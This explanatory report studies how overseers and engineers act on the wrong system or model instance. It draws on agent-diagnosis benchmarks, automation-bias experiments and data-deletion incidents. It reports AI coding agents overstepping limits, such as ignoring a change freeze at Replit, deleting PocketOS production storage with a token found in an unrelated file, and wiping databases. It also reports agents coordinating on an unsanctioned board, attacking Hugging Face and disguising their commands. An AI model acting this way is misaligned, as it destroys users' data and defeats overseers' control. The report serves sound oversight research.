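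Unrelated problems in the same logs also distract agents. When SREGym added faults unrelated to the target failure, diagnosis got worse for every pairing of agent and model. In several cases the agent had found evidence of the real cause but set it aside because it didn't fit the unrelated problem the agent was investigating. This looks a lot like the "mind set" that investigators found at nuclear plants.

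### Telling good suggestions from bad ones

A model's stated confidence would help if it were calibrated, meaning that about eight in ten of the suggestions it marks as 80% certain turn out to be right. OpenRCA, ITBench-AA and LongRCA Bench score only the answer, regardless of the model's confidence, so their scores don't measure calibration. A company could measure it by recording the stated confidence with each suggestion and checking whether its engineers later find that the suggestion was right.

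*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which examines an agent's steps as well as its conclusion, found that agents could name the right cause of a failure without tracing the failure to the affected part of the system or making the checks needed to confirm the cause. An agent that skips those checks won't notice when it is wrong. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) sorted the reasoning failures of six models into 16 types and identified failures that predict whether the final answer is correct. Reviewers could look for those failures instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

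A model may also hold better information than its answer shows. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to identify the decisive step from the internal activity of small open models. For Qwen 7B on the shorter runs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. Some of that advantage may come from the probe's training on labelled examples from the benchmark.

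Another option is to ask for a ranked list of suspects, which helps to the extent that the right target is on the list but not first. Deng and colleagues report a similar measure for steps. GLM-5.2, given the whole transcript at once, named the exact step in 17.9% of Who&When runs but came within three steps of it in 68.5%. A person who read the seven steps centered on the suggestion would have seen the right one about two thirds of the time. (The shorter runs average only nine steps, so in those that means reading most of the transcript.) DeFA raised the exact score to 52.7%, but the score within three steps only to 71.7%.

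Someone still has to choose from the list. When Zhang and colleagues removed RCTA's method of collecting candidate steps, the evidence included the true step less often. Final accuracy fell by a smaller amount, from 28% to 22%, and that drop could have been due to chance. A list is also most useful to an operator who can inspect each suspect without causing harm, and much less useful to one who would have to shut each suspect down to check it.

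### How the tests differ from a live incident

OpenRCA is easier than a real incident in some ways. The question gives the time window, the number of failures and the possible answers. Three engineers also removed cases whose cause they could not identify from the data, or whose label did not match the data, which helped cut the set from 412 to 335. An operator on call can't discard confusing incidents. But *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that OpenRCA supplies no verified period of normal running to compare the failure with. This makes the test harder than a real incident in another way, because an operator would usually know what a normal day looks like.

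*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that popular public component benchmarks use simple faults and service connections, which might lead people to overestimate how well root cause analysis methods work. Its replacement benchmark has 1,430 failures, including some that spread through the system in more complicated ways.

The correct answer for an agent failure is often open to dispute. Before experts settled the labels for LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators who had studied the same run agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. Some of the model answers scored as errors are therefore probably defensible readings of a messy transcript. The annotators and models also had the complete record of a run known to have failed, whereas an overseer watching a running agent has only the record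 so far and may not know that anything is wrong.

An average across several systems can also mislead a company choosing a tool for its own system. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examined 11 subsystems from three component benchmarks and found that pooled rankings hide which method performs best on a particular system. A company would learn more by testing the tools on its own past incidents.

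The agents in these transcripts also tend to have different jobs and distinct names, such as WebSurfer and Assistant, which help a model tell them apart. Forty instances of one coding agent lack these differences, so a model's score on the transcripts is a poor guide to how often it would correctly pick out instance 17.

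## Do people notice when a machine points to the wrong target?

People often miss a machine's error even when the correct information is on the same screen. In one experiment, students followed about two thirds of a computer's wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges beside it were always right. This section draws on simulator and laboratory experiments from the 1990s with airline pilots and university students. The machines were warning systems and electronic checklists, not language models.

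Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. If a machine identifies the wrong engine as faulty, a pilot who trusts it may make both errors at once, by shutting down the good engine and leaving the bad one running.

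### Electronic checklists and an engine shutdown

Airline crews use checklists to make sure they complete every step of a procedure. In the early 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were testing whether a computer could keep track of the steps. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had twelve crews from one major airline use a paper checklist and two electronic designs in a flight simulator. One design required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other sensed that an item was complete and marked it off without asking.

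In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) reported how crews handled an engine shutdown, probably in the same set of simulated flights. They compared the paper checklist with the two electronic ones, and crews who acted from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. They concluded that both memorised steps and automatic checklists can discourage crews from gathering information. A crew that acts from memory may finish the procedure before anyone has looked at the evidence. A crew with an automatic checklist may read the engine's state from the checklist instead of the engine's own instruments.

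The best-known figures come from the trade magazine Aviation Today, which reported that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with "auto-sensing equipment". The magazine did not say which engine they shut down or name the study, but the description fits this one.

In *Automation*, a later report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka writes that the 1992 crews had to decide which of two engines was more damaged. In a questionnaire she based on the incident, the computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. If the simulator used the same arrangement, the 75% were probably crews who shut down the less damaged engine on the computer's advice. But the published percentages don't establish this, so they shouldn't be quoted as a rate of wrong-engine shutdowns.

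The experiment was also small. If the twelve crews were divided equally among the three checklists, the result compares one crew out of four with three out of four. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. The experiment shows how an automatic checklist might mislead a crew, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

### A fire that only one message reported

In another experiment, airline pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the crew-alerting system, which displays warnings about the engines and other equipment, falsely reported an engine fire. Before the pilots flew, the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

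Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that an alert message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues on pilots in such simulated flights, found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been present. A pilot who remembers a confirming cue will honestly report having checked, so investigators who rely on interviews may overestimate how much pilots checked. An overseer's account of why she stopped a particular AI model could be wrong in the same way.

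The false fire message was only partly a wrong-target error, because no other engine needed attention. This probably made the pilots' task harder in one respect, since the only evidence against the message was that the other five indicators showed no fire, and a pilot could notice that only by deliberately checking them. At Kegworth, the damaged engine was producing abnormal readings that a pilot could have found.

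### Better scores overall, worse on the machine's errors

Neither pilot experiment shows how people would have done without a machine. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

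Each student faced 100 events over eight flights of just over eight minutes each. The aid gave no instruction for six events and a wrong one for another six. The experimenters told the students in advance that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, but 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59%.)

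Yet the aided students did better over the whole session. The second row of this table comes from subtracting the first from the third.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid was right on 88 events, and the students who used it scored just under 89, about as well as the aid would have done alone. They corrected nearly six of the aid's twelve errors but made errors on about five events that it had got right.

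These figures also suggest that such an aid stops being worth having when it fails on roughly one event in five. When it was right, it raised a student's chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and when it failed, it lowered that chance by about 52 points. The break-even failure rate could well be higher, because the scoring made the twelve failures easy for the unaided group. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, and when the aid falsely reported a gauge in the red, unaided students, who never saw the message, were correct if they did nothing. People might also check more if the aid failed more often.

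The AI systems in the last section were often wrong more than one time in five, but engineers would not necessarily do better without them. Reading a gauge is easy, but an engineer working alone may have little chance of finding the faulty component among thousands of log entries, so correct advice could help her much more than it helped the students. The calculation also gives every error the same weight, although shutting down the wrong engine is far worse than pressing a button late. A few errors that serious can outweigh many small gains.

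### Not looking, or looking and dismissing

Automation bias could lead to an error in at least three ways. The pilot might never look at the gauges. He might see that they disagree with the machine and decide that the machine is right. Or he might look at them without taking in what they show.

The difference matters for preventing these errors. A display that puts the contradictory reading in front of people should help if they don't look, but it won't help if they look and then dismiss what they see.

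Skitka used the two-engine questionnaire to separate the first two explanations. Seventy students read that the computer pointed to engine 1 and the gauges pointed to engine 2, then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. Each choice gave a reliability for the computer and for the gauges, and placed the nearest airport close by or far away.

The students showed no general preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01. When either source was more reliable than the other, most students followed the more reliable one, regardless of how far away the airport was. When the two were equally reliable, the students split about evenly. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check the other instruments, and that they do not give those instruments less weight after checking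 them.

However, the near-zero average hid individual preferences. The two most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33. A student with the higher score followed the computer in 12 of the 18 choices, even though both sources had the same mix of reliabilities. Students who scored as more closed-minded on a personality test leaned slightly more towards the computer.

The questionnaire is good evidence against a blanket preference for machines, but it left out most of what makes a real decision difficult. The students were not flying an aircraft, and the text stated outright that the sources disagreed. A pilot has to notice the disagreement and decide what it means, often after starting to act. The airline pilots' false memories suggest that accepting a warning can affect what people later believe they saw. Failing to look may therefore explain most of the students' errors but not all of the pilots'.

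Researchers also disagree about whether the underlying problem is too much trust. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss an "overtrust account" and a "cognitive heuristic account", in which people use the machine to save mental effort. The student experiment doesn't fit a simple version of the overtrust account well. The aided students followed the aid's errors even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

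Trust still made some difference. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them. (Skitka's summary states the opposite, but the correlations she reports are negative.) It isn't clear whether suspicion led students to check more often, or whether students who checked more often caught more of the aid's errors and rated it lower as a result.

### A preference for doing something

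A warning system usually recommends action, while normal gauge readings imply that none is needed. Some apparent deference to machines might therefore be a preference for acting. The airplane questionnaire could not test this because both sources recommended shutting down an engine. Skitka therefore wrote two more questionnaires.

In one study, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed while the computer reported no problem. The students chose to shut down in a little over two thirds of cases, regardless of which source supported it. Their preference for shutting down was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity.

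The other questionnaire asked 69 students whether to stop a car that might have an engine problem. They leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood, even when the less reliable source had reported the problem. In a dangerous neighbourhood they showed no such preference.

These choices were not always mistakes. If a shutdown would lose a few hours of electricity and an overheating reactor could injure people, it makes sense to act on fairly weak evidence. The same reasoning could mislead someone who is choosing a target, because stopping the wrong one can leave the right one running. Suppose an AI system reports that instance 17 is deleting files, but the logs for instance 17 look normal. The overseer may stop instance 17 anyway, to be safe. If instance 71 is deleting the files, the deletions will continue, and she may believe she has dealt with them.

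### What makes people check

Skitka tested whether telling people to check the aid would help, using a shorter version of the same flight task with 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group heard that they could verify the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and another heard that they must. The third group also heard that they must verify, and was told that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and what errors result. Half of the students in the study also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

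| What the students heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could verify | 3.84 |
| They must verify | 3.31 |
| They must verify, and how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. Neither the on-screen prompt nor the presence of a second crew member had a measurable effect. Students missed an average of 1.85 out of six events when the aid was silent, and no form of training reduced that number.

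This difference may arise because a wrong instruction gives the student something to check. When the aid gives no prompt, the student has to keep scanning the gauges without a cue, and a lecture about automation doesn't provide one.

Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, but those students had only heard about the errors. Practice with an aid that fails, with feedback after each failure, might work better, but Skitka's experiment did not test this.

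People who feel responsible for the outcome seem to check better. Mosier and colleagues found that the airline pilots who reported feeling personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to compare it with other cues and less likely to make errors. The experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Similarly, the students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions.

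These results don't support holding operators accountable as a way to make them check more. The pilots' sense of accountability was self-reported, and the researchers found its link with checking only when they went back through the data. Careful pilots may simply tend to feel accountable. When the researchers imposed accountability from outside, as an employer would, it did not help.

Workload is a common explanation for skipped checks, since a busy person has less time to look around. The student experiments did not vary the workload, so they can't show how much it matters. They do show that people skip checks without gaining anything obvious. Students with the aid reported the same difficulty and effort as students without it. They also did no better at the joystick task, so the attention they saved on the gauges did not improve their flying.

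The checks in these experiments were also very easy, because the gauges and map were a few centimetres from the aid's message. An engineer may need an hour in the logs to check an AI system's diagnosis. Since some students skipped even a glance, engineers probably skip this longer check sometimes. On the other hand, engineers know their systems and have more to lose than students earning course credit. The airline pilots also had expertise and were still misled by the false fire, but they were in a simulator, where no lives were at risk.

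### From a warning message to an AI system's advice

Two features of current AI systems might change these results. They can state how confident they are, and they can give reasons.

The questionnaires offer some support for showing people how reliable a machine is, because the students used the percentages sensibly. But those percentages were true by definition, and each choice showed the computer's figure next to the one for the gauges. In the flight task, the students also knew that the gauges were perfect and the aid was not, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Knowing in general that a machine can be wrong evidently helps people much less than seeing that another source contradicts it now.

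A confidence figure shown alone, such as "instance 17, 90%", resembles the flight task more than the questionnaire. The overseer learns from it that the system might be wrong, but she sees no evidence that it is. If the system is also overconfident, the figure gives her a reason to stop looking. If the system is well calibrated, a lower figure might prompt her to check.

Explanations could make people more or less likely to notice a wrong target. These experiments can't settle which, because their aids announced events and gave instructions without arguing for them. An explanation that sends the overseer to a particular log entry makes checking easier, and she may find that the entry belongs to another instance. An explanation that only summarises the logs may feel like the evidence itself. The pilots who acted on the false fire warning were given no account of the fire, though some of them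 later supplied the missing details from memory. A language model can supply those details along with the warning, and can write them as fluently for the wrong engine as for the right one.

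## What happened when people and AI agents acted on the wrong computer system?

Between 2017 and 2026, engineers and AI agents mistakenly deleted live databases, customers' sites and working files. Software companies run a production system, which customers use, alongside copies for testing (often called staging) or backup, and they make the copies as similar to the original as they can. Most of the damaging commands did not identify their target as the live system. Accounts of these incidents come mainly from companies' own reviews and from founders who lost data. They show how individual errors happened, but can't show how often such errors occur.

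### GitLab: the other server was already empty

In January 2017, GitLab, which hosts software projects, kept its main database on one server, db1, and a continuously updated copy on another, db2. On 31 January a heavy load broke the copying, so engineers had to empty db2 and copy everything across again. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the copying program hung without a useful message after they emptied db2. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files behind. He meant to empty the directory on db2 again but ran the deletion on db1 instead.

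He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left, according to an earlier incident note from GitLab (2017).

A person made this slip, with no AI involved. The engineer meant to act on db2, and the servers' full addresses differed by one character, like the valve numbers at Surry. GitLab's account mentions no second person who approved the command. The deletion was also unnecessary, because the copying program normally waits silently until the main server starts sending data. Another engineer knew this but wasn't there that night.

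As at Hatch in 1982, the error was so damaging because the duplicate was already out of service. With db2 empty, db1 held the only running copy. There were no daily backups either, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing. The mail system had rejected its warnings. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost the changes made after the snapshot, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

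### Atlassian: a sound script with the wrong list

On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, set out to delete an outdated app from its customers' sites. The team requesting the deletion gave the team running it the identifiers of customers' entire sites instead of those of the app. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

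Atlassian's review (2022) explains why nobody caught the error beforehand. The peer reviewers checked which interface the script called and how, but not the identifiers. Testing in staging could not have caught the error, because the identifiers did not exist there. Engineers then ran the script successfully on 30 production sites, whose identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding and were the right kind. This trial did not test the list for the next run, which contained the error.

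Here people made the error when they named the target. They specified the site instead of the app it contained, and the script did exactly what it was told. Atlassian attributes the error to a "communication gap" between the teams, which could mean that someone pulled the wrong list or that the requesting team misunderstood what the other team needed.

Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script had used a standard deletion process. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started. If the script ran at an even pace, about two thirds of the sites were still intact then. Engineers connected the complaint with the script at 08:53, 52 minutes after it had finished. Atlassian took until 18 April to restore every site, but no customer lost more than five minutes of data.

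### Replit: an instruction the agent disregarded

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the contents of the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked.

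The clearest failure was that the agent disregarded an instruction to freeze changes. It is doubtful that it also picked the wrong target. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, which suggests that the agent had been developing on the live database all along. If so, there was no test database it could have confused with the live one. An approver who knew about the freeze could have refused the command without looking up any identifier.

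### DataTalks.Club: a command that named no target

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. Late on 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, describes what went wrong:

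1. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated his existing servers as missing, and the agent started creating duplicates.
2. He stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. While it worked, he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev did not notice.
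4. The agent proposed finishing the job with `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file.

The command would have looked the same if the file had still listed only duplicates. Grigorev found the proposal logical because Terraform had created the duplicates, so it should remove them. The command destroyed the database, the network and the servers behind the course platform, along with two and a half years of students' work.

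In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he had switched off the agent's permission prompts. He had also told it explicitly to leave production alone and to show him a list before deleting anything. He says in the interview that he agreed to the destroy command, but in his first account he only failed to stop it. In both versions, he thought he was letting the agent delete duplicates and didn't notice that it had chosen the wrong target.

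Grigorev blames himself, partly because he mentioned the archive before checking that the cleanup was finished. He also admits that the agent advised him to keep the new website separate from the old setup, and that he refused to do so to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. These are good reasons for him to accept responsibility, but the agent had replaced the file that determined what the command would delete.

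Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the agent destroyed production only after the missing file had been restored.

The deletion also removed the automatic backups from Grigorev's account. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the loss. One table in the recovered database had 1,943,200 rows.

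### PocketOS: production storage deleted from a staging task

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of stored data) at the hosting company Railway. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds.

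No one asked for or approved the deletion. The agent made two mistakes. It chose an action that the task did not call for, even on a staging volume, and it applied that action to production.

The request identified its target by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb", without a name or an environment. Railway's documentation shows how this could mislead. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, such as staging. The deletion request applies to the volume, and a support thread, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, indicates that one volume could have instances in several environments.

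PocketOS may have used one volume for both staging and production. If so, the agent chose the wrong level and deleted the whole volume when its task concerned only the staging part. Or production may have had its own volume, and the agent used the wrong identifier. Neither Crane nor Railway says which happened.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied, in what Crane calls a confession, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But a language model writes such a reply from the conversation so far, and Crane asked after the damage was obvious. The reply is not evidence of the agent's reasons, just as the pilots' false memories were not evidence of a fire. It does give a reason to check whether the two environments shared a volume, which PocketOS's Railway settings would show.

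Crane also presents the reply as proof that the agent broke its safety rules. One rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to a production database, so the agent did disregard the spirit of its instructions, but this is a weaker case of disobedience than breaking the freeze at Replit.

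### Did PocketOS lose its data?

Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, and much of the later coverage repeats it. When he wrote it, the newest backup he could use was three months old. His customers were serving people at rental counters without any record of their bookings, and he was helping to rebuild those records from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states on the company's behalf that the customer has "all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's own post of 27 April, which confirms the recovery. PocketOS therefore lost the use of three months of data for about three days, but did not lose it permanently. (Crane's post says that Railway recovered the data. That it recovered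 every record is Railway's statement.)

The two sides also disagreed about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume, so they were deleted with it. Railway says that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that it keeps separate off-site disaster backups. It does not say which copy it used to restore the data. Its customers had no reason to expect deleted data to be recovered. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through this route was immediate and permanent.

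Crane complained that every Railway access token gave full control. Railway answered that narrower ones existed, but conceded that its setup process steered people towards the broadest kind. Crane and Railway agree that the token in the file could delete production storage. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions made this way.

### Three more deletions

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, summarises the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure using a disposable "shadow" database that it empties first. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and the command wiped all 22 tables. Backups restored part of the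 data.

This is a purer wrong-target error than the PocketOS incident. The command is supposed to empty the shadow database, but the agent gave it the wrong address. The word "diff" also makes the command sound read-only.

A settings file can also supply the wrong address. Prisma, which makes the database software in that command, describes a request to change one field that ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at production. Prisma adds that when its older tools refused to run without a person present, the error message named the option that would override the refusal. An agent trying to complete its task could use that option.

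In the third case, from September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the agent wrote its own cleanup script. The script protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. It deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with the stored history that could have restored them, and the developer had no other backup.

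The agent had named the right folder, but the path pointed to a different location. The September and July accounts each rely on one user's post, and the September post is no longer on Reddit, so their details are less certain than those of the GitLab and Atlassian incidents.

### What an approver would have had to know

A common proposal is to have a person approve any destructive command. The table lists what the command showed in each case and what else the approver would have needed to know.

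| Case | How the command identified its target | Fact needed to spot the error | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | A directory on whichever server the engineer was using | He was on db1 | Human slip |
| Atlassian | A list of identifiers | They belonged to sites, not to the app | Human error in naming |
| Replit | The application's database | It was live, and a freeze was in force | Agent disregarded an instruction |
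| DataTalks.Club | No target in the command; Terraform read the state file | The agent had replaced that file | Agent's wrong choice, which a person let through |
| PocketOS | An identifier beginning "3d2c42fb" | It covered production storage | Agent's wrong choice, in an action nobody requested |
| Personal website, July 2026 | An address given as the shadow database | The address was production, and the command would empty it | Agent's wrong choice |
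| Live files, September 2026 | A folder of test copies | Folders inside it led to live files | Agent's wrong choice, in its own script |

In most of these cases, the approver needed a fact that was not in the command, such as the contents of a file or the meaning of an identifier, so reading the command more carefully would not have been enough. Expertise didn't supply that fact either. Grigorev teaches Terraform and says he knows exactly what `terraform destroy` does, but the file that determined its effect had changed shortly before.

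Grigorev had caught an earlier problem the same evening. Terraform listed about a hundred resources to create when he expected five or six, so he stopped the agent. Terraform normally prints a similar list before it destroys anything and waits for a "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes the destroy command as "auto-approve", an option that skips the wait. If Terraform had waited, he could have seen a database on the list, which the command itself did not show.

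At PocketOS, someone could have looked up the volume's identifier by listing the project's volumes through Railway's interface. But the lookup would have to show which environments the volume served. An approver who saw only a familiar name like "database" might still have allowed the deletion, especially if staging and production used the same name. Crane wants Railway to make people type a volume's name before deleting it, but they could make the same mistake if the name doesn't identify the environment.

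It is safer to assume that both people and AI agents can confuse two systems that look alike at the moment of acting. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows production and staging are different, whereas an agent often doesn't. That may be true of some agents, but GitLab's engineer knew the difference between his two servers and still emptied the wrong one.

### Counting the incidents

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of AI agents acting on the wrong computer system. The closest thing is an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor labels AI events as incidents or hazards and provides short machine-written summaries of them.

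The OECD's PocketOS entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), shows why such a record is a poor basis for a count. It reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. However, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. Railway later restored the lost data. The entry also attributes the deletion to a misread task, without separating the choice of the wrong volume from the decision to delete one.

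A useful count would need an agreed definition, a check on each case after recovery, and some measure of how often agents run destructive commands without trouble. Even the NRC's mandatory reports missed some wrong-unit errors, and software companies have mostly chosen whether to report accidents publicly. A founder may need publicity to get help after an agent deletes the production database, but has little reason to write about an agent mistakenly deleting an empty test database.

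The known cases therefore lean towards large losses and small companies. They may also make recovery look more likely than it is. GitLab, AWS and Railway all found a usable copy that the customer or the engineers had not planned to rely on, and a company without such a copy might have closed before anyone wrote a review.

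## How can an overseer stop, roll back or test the wrong model instance?

An overseer who stops the wrong copy of an AI model makes much the same error as the GitLab engineer who emptied the wrong server. The overseer loses a copy that was doing no harm, and the faulty one keeps running. This risk is an inference from how companies name and run their models and from wrong-target errors in other fields. Two 2026 incident reports show how hard it can be to identify an agent or its target, but neither describes an overseer acting on the wrong instance or checkpoint.

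### Four ways to act on the wrong copy

Suppose again that instance 17 is deleting files and the overseer stops instance 71. She may not discover the mistake for some time, because the stop command succeeds and the dashboard lists an instance as stopped. If 17 is between deletions, the alarms also stop, much as the shuddering did at Kegworth.

Rolling back a deployment means returning it to an earlier checkpoint or configuration. The overseer has to specify both the deployment and the version to restore, and can get either wrong. If Tuesday's release introduces a fault and engineers publish an unrelated fix on Wednesday, a command to restore the "previous" version brings back Tuesday's release, which still has the fault.

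The word "rollback" can also mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean undoing an agent's actions, such as a mistaken change to someone's pay. Restoring an older model checkpoint is also called a rollback, but it doesn't undo the agent's actions, so an overseer who hears that the rollback is complete may wrongly believe that files the agent deleted have been recovered.

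An overseer can approve the wrong request when several instances submit requests at once. For example, two copies with the same display name each request permission to change a database. The overseer has read one copy's plan but approves the other's request by mistake. The copy she meant to approve then repeats its request, and she approves that too. Both copies now have permission to change the database, although she has read only one plan.

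It may be hard to tell afterwards which approval covered which action. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists as one of the protocol's weaknesses that a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent behind it.

A team can test one checkpoint and release another by mistake. It might run safety tests on Monday, retrain the model slightly on Tuesday to fix a formatting problem, and then release the retrained model with Monday's passing results, without testing it again. The error could go unnoticed for a long time, because the two checkpoints may answer ordinary requests alike.

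*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example of a mismatch between a model and its documents. OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card, which describes the model and its safety testing. The outdated card doesn't show that anyone tested the wrong checkpoint.

### What makes copies hard to tell apart

Copies of a checkpoint have the same weights and therefore the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a model's hash can group agents from the same release but cannot distinguish individual instances. A hash is therefore a good way to check that a team is releasing the checkpoint it tested, but it cannot identify which of forty copies to stop.

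Display names distinguish the copies only while each name stays with one copy. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to establish which agent had done what for their report for the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

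The agents had chosen their own names. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and another agent with the same task took a name that also began with PHASEONE. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after their first.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages back to the agents that had written and read them. This was harder because the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, which the records lacked, and because agents had disguised some of their own commands in about 7% of the records. The whole investigation, which also covered other questions, took six days on site and roughly $400,000 in computing credits. An overseer who has to stop an agent within minutes can't do that kind of work first.

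An alias, which is a name that points to something else, causes a different problem. For example, "latest" might point to a company's newest checkpoint. Engineers like aliases because they don't have to edit every setting after a release. But the same command can reach one checkpoint on Monday and another on Tuesday, and readers can't tell from a test log that records only "latest" which one the team tested.

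Agents also share credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures showing that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys (passwords that software uses to reach a service), while only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. If ten instances share a key, the service may record all ten as one user. An overseer who revokes the key to stop one instance also cuts off the other nine.

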